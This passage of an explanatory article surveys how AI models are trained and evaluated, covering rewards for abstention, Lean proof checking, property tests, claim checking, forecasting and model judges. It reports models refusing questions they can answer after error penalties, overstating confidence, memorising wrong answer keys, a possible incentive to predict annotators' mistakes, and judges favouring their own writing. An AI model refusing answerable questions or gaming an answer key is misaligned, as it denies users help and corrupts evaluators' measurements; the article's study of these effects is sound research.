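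Shi and colleagues trained four models on ordinary, solvable problems. They used an older algorithm than GRPO, but a refusal again earned the same 0 as an error. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems in one test before training and 8% after. The largest relative reductions in refusal rates exceeded 80%, although the models' average refusal rates before training were only around 20% or less. In nine of the 12 combinations of model and test, the trained model declined no more than 2% of the unanswerable questions.

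Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 81% of the unanswerable word problems, up from 1% with ordinary training. It also declined 94% of unanswerable factual questions, although it had trained only on mathematics. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 5 points or less, but fell by up to 10 points on one small test. The smallest model barely improved, going from 0% to 4% on the word problems. It learned to abstain only when 30% of the training problems were unanswerable.

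A model that had started to decline factual questions in general would also score 94%, because all the answerable questions in these tests were mathematical. Some of the new labels were also wrong. Shi and colleagues reviewed a sample and found that about 13% of o3-mini's alterations had failed, so training probably rewarded some abstentions on problems that still had an answer.

Fine-tuning a model on examples of reasoning can also reduce abstention, even with no reward for matching a reference. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports how many factual questions different models left unanswered. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492, a version fine-tuned on reasoning examples left 76, and a version trained by reinforcement learning left 63. The examples came from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained by reinforcement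 learning, so the fine-tuned version may have copied R1's habit of answering.

DeepSeek's models also show that a model can abstain less and become better calibrated. R1 left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for the earlier DeepSeek-V3, but its calibration error was lower (0.32 against 0.50). Its errors may do less harm if users can see its confidence, though most chatbots don't display it.

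Recent commercial models still sometimes overstate their certainty. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports surprisingly many cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 is more accurate overall than Claude Opus 4.8, but it also makes false factual claims slightly more often. A reward for guessing would produce this pattern, but other parts of training could too.

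### Rewarding abstention

An obvious solution is to penalize errors in the training reward. TruthRL (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, point out that this reward fixes the threshold for answering at 50% confidence. Gao and colleagues compared it with binary grading and with their own method, KARL, on the same factual questions. The last column gives the score with an error penalty of L = 1.

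| Model and reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Binary | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Binary | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
| TruthRL | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |

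TruthRL's reward made both models score far better on the measure it optimizes. But Llama answered only 34.9% of questions correctly with this reward, compared with 56.3% with binary training. Qwen declined to answer five questions in six.

Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". Suppose seven of eight attempts at a hard question are wrong, earning −1 each, and one is "I don't know", earning 0. By the earlier arithmetic, the abstention gets +2.65 and each error gets −0.38. Groups with only errors and abstentions are common early in training, so the model learns to abstain before it has learned which questions it can answer. Once it abstains in every attempt at a question, all the rewards are equal and nothing encourages it to try answering again.

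KARL rewards an abstention only when none of the attempts in the group is correct. Early in training, it also uses some binary grading so that the model first learns what it can answer. Compared with Llama trained on TruthRL's reward, Llama trained with KARL answered another 13% of the questions and got 60% of those right, a modest gain at L = 1.

Rewarding abstention makes some wrong answer keys more harmful. In the triangle example, the model got no training signal when all eight attempts answered 24. If one of the eight is "I don't know" instead, TruthRL's reward gives it +2.65, which pushes the model away from the correct answer and towards claiming ignorance of something it had worked out. KARL does the same, because it treats the model as not knowing the answer when no attempt matches the key.

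The reward for abstaining is also hard to set. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error, and varied the reward *r* for "I don't know". Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. The table shows how often two small models abstained on medical exam questions after training.

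| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite 2B abstains | Qwen 4B abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The questions had four substantive options, so a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right, and never abstaining was reasonable in the top row. In the bottom row, Granite declined every question. Before training it had answered 47% of the questions correctly, and it must have had a better than 65% chance of being right on at least some of them. The test had only about 100 questions, but that is enough to show a jump from 7% to 78%.

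Jha and colleagues had the opposite problem with open-ended mathematics. Granite almost never abstained there before training, so at *r* = −0.25 the algorithm had very few abstentions to reward and the model never learned to abstain. Fine-tuning it first on examples that included "I don't know" solved this but lowered its accuracy considerably.

### Collapse into constant abstention

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found that an error penalty can make a model refuse questions it knows very well. They mixed easy and hard questions so that a model answering all of them would lose points on average. Each reply had to begin with either a set word for answering or a set word for refusing, so they could measure the exact probability that the model would answer.

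Che and colleagues tracked 500 questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B could answer but was not trained on. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. The model could still answer correctly, because it got 94% to 97% right when forced to reply. When the researchers removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. The penalties on hard questions had therefore caused it to refuse the easy ones too.

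This can happen because a model's willingness to answer depends partly on parameters that all questions share. Let *z* be the probability of answering. The push from the rewards is proportional to

$$z(1-z)$$

and so is the pull of the usual safeguard, a penalty for departing from the original model's behavior. At *z* = 0.5 this factor is 0.25, and at *z* = 0.001 it is about 0.001, so both forces are 250 times weaker. The model hardly ever answers, and so hardly ever earns the points that would make answering more likely. Meanwhile its average reward rises from below zero to zero, which looks like progress on a training graph.

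In a single run, a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed by step 10 and didn't begin answering again for about 6,000 steps. By the end, its average probability of answering was only 0.65.

GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty a developer chose. Suppose L = 9, so that answering should be worthwhile only above 90% confidence, and the model answers in one of eight attempts and abstains in the rest. If the answer is wrong, the rewards are −9 and seven 0s, and the answer's advantage is −2.65, compared with +2.65 if it is right. Dividing by the standard deviation has removed the 9, so answering has a positive expected advantage above 50% confidence, whatever penalty the developer set. Che and colleagues confirmed this effect by calculation and in experiments that trained only the decision to answer, but their full-model runs used a different algorithm.

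Rewarding abstention does not always lead to a collapse. Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with TruthRL's reward for 20 steps, and it still averaged 67% accuracy across a large set of tests. Che and colleagues argue that the known successes use a penalty of 1 and possibly questions on which a model that always answered would not lose points. Gao and colleagues' results fit this argument. They also used a penalty of 1, but both of their models had negative scores before training and became very cautious.

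Che and colleagues built their mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, and ordinary refusals don't have to begin with a fixed word. Their result is best read as a warning about combining a high penalty with many questions the model can't answer, which developers could easily do.

### Rewarding stated confidence

Another option is to have the model answer every question and report its confidence, and to leave the decision to abstain until people use it. Damani and colleagues proposed a reward of this kind in 2025, called RLCR, which adds a Brier score for the reported confidence to the usual reward for a correct answer. Che and colleagues analyze a general version. With *g* for a match and *q* for the reported confidence, as before, and α for the weight on correctness, the reward is

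$$R = \alpha g + 1 - (q-g)^2$$

The best report is still *q* = *p*, the true probability of being right, and the expected reward is then

$$E[R] = 1 + (\alpha - 1)\,p + p^2$$

With α = 0, only the accuracy of the reported confidence counts. A model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% scores 0.79 on average. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0%, it scores 1. Training on confidence alone can therefore make a model less accurate on hard questions while it reports its confidence with complete honesty. Che and colleagues recommend an α above 1, so that a higher chance of being right always raises the expected score.

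When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained with α = 2 on the same mixture that had caused the collapse, its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The share of questions on which its confidence was high enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and the average squared error of its confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7B model ended with 94% accuracy.

However, the confidence in these experiments came from a separate component that read the model's internal activity, not from the model's words. Che and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that a model's stated confidence reflects how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer key would distort this reward as it does any Brier score.

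### Predicting the annotator

A model trained to match references can earn its reward by giving its own best answer or by predicting the annotator's answer. These are the same if the annotator is right. They differ when the model can work out the correct answer and also predict the annotator's mistake.

A model that always gives the correct answer loses a point for each wrong reference. If it can predict some of those mistakes, without ever predicting one where the reference is right, it can regain those points by giving the annotator's wrong answer instead. On a test of 100 questions where 10% of the references are wrong and 30% of those mistakes are predictable, this adds three points. The incentive grows as models learn more about the mistakes people make. A model that predicted annotators' answers would almost never abstain, because an answer key has an answer for nearly every question.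 It would also score higher than an honest model on any test with the same kind of mistakes.

Models can memorize the mistakes in an answer key. Opus 4.6 did this with the triangle, and Rahman and colleagues found the same behavior on a larger scale. Their Llama model earned almost the same training reward in mathematics however many of the labels were wrong, so it learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones. Even when its answers were correct, its reasoning often failed to support them. But a model can memorize the answer to one question without any idea of who wrote it, and doing so doesn't help it with the next question.

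Zhu and Kang's results have a similar explanation. During training, their model earned 149% more reward on wrong labels than on correct ones. The wrong labels were the model's own earlier errors, so it only had to repeat them, not predict anyone else's mistakes. When the labels were random numbers, which nobody could predict, its accuracy fell below that of the untrained model.

The database queries are a better test because people made those mistakes, and people tend to make mistakes in patterns. Models trained on the uncorrected examples did worse on a corrected test. They may have learned the annotators' habits, or the bad examples may have taught them less. Telling which happened would require checking whether the models' additional errors were the same kind that the annotators made.

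Other evidence suggests that models do not learn a general tendency to predict the answer key. When up to 30% of the labels were wrong, most of Rahman and colleagues' models improved on standard tests about as much as with correct labels, so they had not learned to give wrong answers to new questions. Additional training beforehand on mathematical text and worked reasoning also helped a Llama model, which then improved even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Wrong labels seem less likely to mislead a model that has a reliable way of working out an answer.

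This evidence is weaker for models that know more than their annotators, which are the main concern. Rahman and colleagues' models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the wrong labels came from the models' own mistakes. A direct test would train a strong model on an answer key that is correct except for one recognizable misconception, such as a common error about probability, then ask it new questions where the misconception applies. If the model answered with the misconception but used the correct rule when nothing rewarded agreement, it would have learned to predict the annotator.

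## Checking an answer without an answer key

Anyone can check that 83 × 97 is a correct factorization of 8,051 by multiplying the two numbers. If an annotator had wrongly listed 8,051 as prime, the multiplication would still show that a model that answered 83 × 97 was right. Evaluators can also test some harder answers without a key, by checking a proof, running a program, looking up the claims in an essay or waiting to see whether a prediction comes true. Each method relies on something that people wrote or chose, and that can be wrong too.

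### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs as code. Whoever writes the proof mostly uses tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "treat each case separately". Lean expands the tactics into a fully detailed proof. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems by the rules of Lean's logic. If a faulty tactic produces an invalid proof, the kernel will normally reject it.

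Lean also lets people leave gaps in a proof by writing `sorry` in place of the missing part, so that the rest of the file still compiles. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends listing the axioms a theorem depends on. A complete proof needs at most three standard axioms, so the list exposes any gap. For unreviewed AI-written proofs, which it groups with code that may be designed to cheat, it recommends a stricter program called Comparator, which takes a trusted copy of the statement and compiles the submitted proof in isolation. Comparator accepts the proof only if it proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check again. The kernel can also have bugs, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a fix for one that could have let a false proof through even with Comparator.

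### Sixty-eight open problems

With a proof checker, researchers can test models on questions that nobody has answered. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized, all of them still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their interest and apparent difficulty.

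A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Of the first five models tested, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, a score of 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 all scored 0%. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but the result did not count because it cost $405.

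One of the two successes was Astra's answer to Problem 74, which an annotator using the experts' best guess as the answer key would have marked wrong. The problem is about infinite networks of points joined by lines. Suppose that in any finite piece of the network, deleting a few lines makes it possible to color the points with two colors so that no line joins two points of the same color. Could the whole network still need infinitely many colors? Erdős and two colleagues suspected that it could, however slowly the permitted number of deletions grew with the size of the piece. Astra proved that if the number grows slowly enough, three colors always suffice.

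Earlier benchmarks of open problems mostly asked for an object that a program could check, such as a particular graph. The task is impossible if no such object exists, which is the case for 10% to 40% of the problems in one of those benchmarks, by its own estimate. Letting the model disprove a conjecture instead of proving it avoids most of this difficulty, although a few conjectures may be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

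The 3% is a low estimate of what AI can do on these problems. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68, which cost over $220,000 in total. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 in total by October 29, 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

The format also gives a score of 0 to a model that finds a valid argument but can't translate it into Lean within the budget, which is much like a grader error. These translations can be very long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that wasn't yet in Lean's library.

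### Whether the formal statement is the right one

The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to judge whether that statement means what the mathematician meant.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem using the calculus theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (roughly, a closed and bounded one) reaches a highest value. A faithful version requires the set to contain at least one point, and states that some point *x* in it satisfies *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in the set. Without the requirement, the theorem is false, because an empty set contains no such *x*. If the order is swapped, so that for every *y* there is some *x* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*), Lean would accept a one-line proof, but the statement is worthless because *x* can be *y* itself.

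Lean's arithmetic can also cause mistakes. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The equation (*n* − 1) + 1 = *n* looks true for every natural number *n*, but in Lean it fails at *n* = 0, where the left side is 1.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched five popular Lean benchmarks and their variants for such faults. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings. Many of these need a person's judgment, but 398 came with a mechanical demonstration of a fault, such as a counterexample. The faults can move scores in either direction. Two models scored 0 on 20 problems whose statements were impossible to prove. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. On another benchmark, many statements were weaker than the original problems, and repairing them lowered the scores.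 A similar mistake outside this benchmark let the AI system Aristotle resolve Erdős Problem 124 by proving a weaker version than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Sometimes an answer is hard to check because the original wording of the problem is ambiguous. One Erdős problem uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings, to describe a set of numbers. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI system disproved the claim under one reading and proved it under another, while the claim remains open under a third.

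Careful people often make these mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal, and reviewed each one in depth. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited the Lean versions and found mistakes in 11. They also found that seven of the published theorems were false as written, usually because of a trivial omission. In one, a bound contains the logarithm of a quantity that the theorem allows to equal 1, which makes the bound zero.

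Browning and colleagues also count 511 corrections to mistranslated statements in Formal Conjectures, a public library of 3,604 statements. FrontierMath Erdős took 50 of its 68 statements from that library. An AI system translated the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI says errors may remain and has sought further expert review.

Many bad translations make a conjecture trivially true or trivially false, which would make it easy for a model to prove or disprove. Astra failed on 63 of the benchmark's conjectures, even though it tried most of those several times, so gross errors in these statements are unlikely. A subtle error could still leave a problem just as hard as the intended one.

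Reading formal statements is far less work than reading proofs, but people can still fall behind on it. OpenAI published results on 372 problems on October 6, 2026, and 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (*On mass-produced math*, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### Running a program against its properties

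Most software has no formal proof, but anyone can check it by running it. The tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected working code because programmers had written the tests around one particular fix. A property test avoids this by checking a condition that every correct solution must satisfy.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, define the goal as follows. For a program *f*, a set of inputs *X*, a condition *pre* that valid inputs meet and a property *P*,

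$$\forall x \in X:\ \text{pre}(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x))$$

The property must hold for every valid input. Nobody can try them all, so a generator draws a sample, and a second piece of code, called the oracle, checks the property on each output. If the check fails, the testing library searches for a smaller input that also fails and reports it.

One property of a correct sorting program is that its output is in order. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a faulty sorting program that loses repeated numbers, so it turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. The program passes a test that checks only the order, but fails once the test also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Neither property depends on how the program works or what its functions are called, so a solution that looks nothing like the annotator's can pass.

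Property tests can show that the reference itself is wrong. Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues ran a much larger set of tests on the 164 reference solutions in HumanEval, a well-known programming benchmark, and 21 solutions failed (*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, 2025). For 16 of those 21, they had Claude Sonnet 4 write both property tests and ordinary tests with fixed inputs and outputs. Each kind exposed 11 of the 16 faulty solutions, and together they exposed 13.

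Naziri and colleagues did the same with widely used software, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. An AI agent wrote the tests, taking 78% of the properties from the programs' documentation. Of 136 bug reports that did not duplicate someone else's, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected three, and the rest were awaiting a reply. A benchmark that treated the programs' existing behavior as correct would have marked down a model for getting those 65 cases right.

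This approach treats the documentation as the authority, however, and a test can misread it. In an earlier evaluation of the same agent on Python packages, its developers reviewed 50 of the failures it reported and judged only 28 to be real bugs. In a benchmark, the other 22 would have been test errors that could have lowered the scores of correct programs. Some oracles also compare a program's output with that of another program, which makes the second program a reference.

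Wrong programs can pass too, if the generator never draws the input that breaks them. If a bug affects a share *b* of the inputs, *n* independent random inputs all miss it with probability

$$(1-b)^n$$

If a bug affects one input in a thousand, 100 random inputs will miss it about 90% of the time, so the generator has to aim at unusual cases. Jing and colleagues measured how well models do this by planting 365 bugs in Python libraries, most of which generic random inputs would almost never trigger. Models instructed to write property tests found between 42% and 83% of the bugs. A property could catch every planted bug, which is not true of all real bugs. It is much harder to write a property that detects a badly drawn button or a fault that depends on network timing.

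Adding more tests is not enough if they come from a reference solution. Language models generated many of LiveCodeBench's tests from reference solutions. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) took AI-written programs that had passed the benchmark's tests and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode, which found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

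Some benchmark designers have begun to test required behavior instead. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, proposes replacing tests derived from one solution with property tests and comparisons among several implementations. *GameEngineBench* (2026) ties 1,032 of its 1,114 tests to stated requirements and runs its tests on deliberately broken solutions to see whether they detect the faults. Its reference solutions all pass, but this doesn't prove that every other correct solution would.

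### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Evaluators can check a response that can't be run or proved, such as a biography or a medical explanation, by looking up each of its claims separately. FActScore, a method that Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a response into short statements that each contain one fact and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. Human checkers using this measure found support for only 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies.

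SAFE, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with web searches. A language model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, searches for evidence, and decides whether the results support it. SAFE cost about a twentieth as much as human checkers and agreed with them on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. If both were right wherever they agreed, SAFE was right about 93% of the time. The human checkers had worked from Wikipedia, so some of the disagreements may reflect different sources rather than carelessness.

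FActScore measures only precision, so a response with a single safe claim can get full marks. The SAFE researchers added a measure of recall. If *S* claims have support, *N* do not, and a reader wants about *K* facts, the two parts are

$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

and the score is 2*PR<sub>K</sub>*/(*P* + *R<sub>K</sub>*). Suppose *K* is 20. A short answer with 9 supported claims and 1 unsupported one scores 0.60, while a long answer with 32 supported and 8 unsupported scores 0.89. FActScore prefers the short answer, by 0.90 to 0.80. The choice of *K* therefore acts much like an error penalty, in that it decides how many false statements a more informative answer may contain.

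Later work has tried to make the checks faster. VeriFastScore (2025) trains one small model to extract and check all the claims in a single pass. It is 6.6 times as fast as the older VeriScore method, and its scores for individual responses correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80. But the correlation only measures agreement with another program, so VeriFastScore may have learned VeriScore's mistakes.

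A model's agreement with human labels depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In Valjakka and colleagues' 2026 experiment on whole answers, GPT-5.4's agreement rose from 57% to 86% once its instructions no longer counted omitted details as false.

Claim checking gives credit for correct details that a short reference leaves out. In the footbridge example, "the March flood cracked its eastern pier" could earn points for the month and the pier as well as the flood. But the sources used for checking then become the new reference. If every website blames the flood and only the town's paper records mention rusted cables, a checker that searches the web will mark the correct answer unsupported. The same can happen with a discovery made last week, before the sources cover it. Still, the sources are much broader than one annotator's answer, and a person can inspect the evidence behind each verdict.

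Scoring methods treat uncertainty inconsistently. FActScore leaves refusals out of its average, so declining to answer doesn't lower the score, while SAFE's measure gives 0 to an answer with no supported claims. A program can also remove a hedge before the claim is checked, for example by shortening "the bridge probably closed because of a flood" to "the bridge closed because of a flood".

### Waiting for the outcome

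A question about the future, such as whether the Tarn footbridge will reopen by June 1, has no reference answer until the outcome is known. The model gives a probability, and the evaluator later scores it against the outcome using a rule that rewards honest probabilities, such as the Brier score.

ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, has worked this way since 2024, using questions whose answers nobody knows when the models submit their forecasts. It reports the squared error, so lower is better, and adjusts for the difficulty of the questions. Always answering 50% would give an unadjusted error of 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, had an adjusted error of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The institute projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a wide margin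 of uncertainty, so the gap may well have closed.

Scoring forecasts against what happens can reward a model for correctly disagreeing with the crowd. If the crowd gives a closed bridge a 90% chance of reopening and a model gives it 20%, and the bridge stays shut, the crowd's squared error is 0.81 and the model's is 0.04. But one event is weak evidence that the model forecasts better, because something with a 90% chance still fails to happen one time in ten.

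Smaller disagreements take many questions to settle. Suppose the true chance is always 70%, and one model reports 70% while another reports 60%. The first model's average advantage is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 per question, but its advantage on a single question varies with a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes about 340 independent questions for the expected advantage to reach two standard errors. Questions about the same election or war aren't independent, so a real test would need more.

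Someone also has to write questions that will have clear answers after the event. "Will the bridge reopen?" is ambiguous if the council opens it only to pedestrians on weekends. A benchmark about next year's events can't help a company decide which model to release this month. Testing on past events would be quicker, but the outcome may be in the model's training data.

### What each check can cover

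| Check | Questions it suits | Main cost | What people still supply | Correct disagreement | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Mathematics that Lean can express | Translating the argument into Lean | The formal statement | Settled by the proof | No credit |
| Execution | Programs with clear requirements | Writing good properties and inputs | The requirements | Rewarded if the properties are right | No credit |
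| Evidence | Factual writing | Searching for every claim | The choice of sources | Rewarded if a source supports it | Depends on the method |
| Outcomes | Events with a clear result | Waiting | The question and how to settle it | Rewarded after enough events | Rewarded |

Giving no credit for doubt matters less in formal proof than in an ordinary test, where a guess sometimes matches the reference. A bogus proof has almost no chance of passing Lean's checker, so a model gains almost nothing by submitting one. A program with a rare bug has a much better chance of passing its tests, so a model still has an incentive to submit code it is unsure of.

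An evaluator could also combine a proof checker with a forecast. Before each attempt, the model would output its probability of success, and Lean's check of the proof would show within days whether it had succeeded. A model that resolved two of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős would score 3% on the leaderboard whatever it had predicted. The average squared error of its forecasts would be about 0.03 if it had given each attempt a 3% chance of success, but 0.79 if it had given each a 90% chance.

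## Model judges, agreement between answers, and tests of belief

A legal memo or a research plan has no proof to check or program to run, and its outcome may never be known. An evaluator can still ask a person or a model which of two answers is better, look for contradictions between answers, or test whether a model changes its answer under pressure. These methods don't need a reference answer, so they don't penalize a response just for differing from one. But a judge can be mistaken about the right answer, and answers that agree can all be wrong.

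### Judges without a key

A model judge can rate one response on a scale, check it against a rubric, or pick the better of two. Ratings on a scale are the least dependable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on responses to 5,000 prompts. The judges' ratings of the same response varied between runs, and ratings bunched near the top of the scale because most responses look good when there is nothing to compare them with. Showing a judge two responses together makes differences easier to see, but many judges favor a response because it comes first or second, so evaluators often ask twice, with the order reversed.

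*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early study in which strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat. It also cites findings that judges favor their own writing, partly because the text is familiar, so they would also favor other models with a similar style. Asking the same judge again doesn't expose this bias. In another study it cites, two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human raters' scores.

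In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of long financial tasks, a detailed rubric raised the correlation between a model judge's scores and human experts' scores from 0.20 to 0.62. The judge still rated the models' work more highly than the experts did. The researchers also left Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of one comparison because, as a judge, it appeared to favor its own work.

Daniel Deutsch, Rotem Dror and Dan Roth explained in 2022 why a metric without a reference tends to favor outputs like its own. Suppose the metric scores a translation *c* of a text *x* by how probable a model *M* finds it:

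$$\text{score}(c) = \log P_M(c \mid x)$$

The highest score goes to the translation with the highest probability under *M*, which is roughly the one *M* would write. A better human translation scores lower. A similarity score likewise penalizes a better answer for differing from its reference, and here *M*'s most probable output serves as the reference. Deutsch, Dror and Roth recommended using reference-free metrics to diagnose models, not to measure progress.

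Their argument applies less directly to a judge that reads instructions and gives reasons, but the evidence of self-preference suggests that some of the problem remains. Training judges on human ratings doesn't remove it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that these judges inherit the raters' biases, which may include the dislike of hedged answers.

### Judges that cannot answer the question

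A judge without an answer key has to work out the answer, or at least recognize it. The researchers who built BFF-Bench, a 2025 set of 160 business and finance questions, measured how much this ability affects grading. They combined the set with questions from an older benchmark, whose faulty references they corrected, and had people grade 1,200 responses. They then separated the questions each judge could answer correctly from those it could not.

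The table shows how well five judges agreed with the human graders in one of the two grading formats. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. "Own" means the judge used its own answer as the reference.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own | Expert's | Could not answer: no reference | Own | Expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
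| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on questions it could not answer. Those questions may also be harder to grade, but that can't explain most of the drop, because GPT-4o reached 0.83 on them when given an expert's reference. An average over a whole benchmark can hide this drop if the judge knows most of the answers.

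In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges answer questions themselves before grading responses. A judge's own answer helped only when it was right. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the method beat ordinary judging only once a judge could answer more than half of the questions correctly. They expect the threshold to differ elsewhere, and warn that a judge with a wrong answer may penalize a correct response for not matching it.

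The judge's own answers in effect serve as the answer key, so the key error rate *e* is the judge's error rate. If the judge is right on 70% of the questions, a perfect model scores 70%. A model that is right on only those questions and repeats the judge's mistake on 60% of the others scores 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 88%.

Judges can also grade badly when they know the answer. Without the self-made key, the judges that Lin and colleagues tested marked too many responses correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. Even strong judges often accepted wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves. After controlling for whether the response was right, Lin and colleagues found that the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging responses to it well was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases. These findings can be reconciled with the BFF-Bench results, because knowing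 the answer gives a judge more to go on, but a plausible response can still mislead it.

### Experts' choices between research proposals

For some questions, the best available answer key is an expert's opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs, and then revised the scores.

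At first, the researchers' preferences matched 53% of the time, about what chance would give. After the discussions, preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence matched those of researchers from outside the discussion 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of the labels, or 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

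The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. With only 92 pairs, the margin is about 10 points either way, and all the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 scored only 48% when set to low reasoning effort.

These scores could mean that the models judge research badly, or that they have good reasons to disagree with the researchers. Label errors alone can't close the gap if researchers make their mistakes independently. Suppose each researcher picks the better proposal with probability *r*. Two of them then agree with probability

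$$r^2 + (1-r)^2$$

which equals 0.77 when *r* is about 0.87. A perfect judge would agree with 87% of the labels, and a model that agrees with 60% would be right about 64% of the time.

The calculation fails if the researchers share a mistake. If they all overrated the same kind of project, they would agree with each other, and a model that rated those projects correctly would lose points. Their recorded discussions suggest that some labels depend on open questions. Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalize, and another 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal. Running the proposed experiments would settle some of these disputes but would cost far more than a set of labels.

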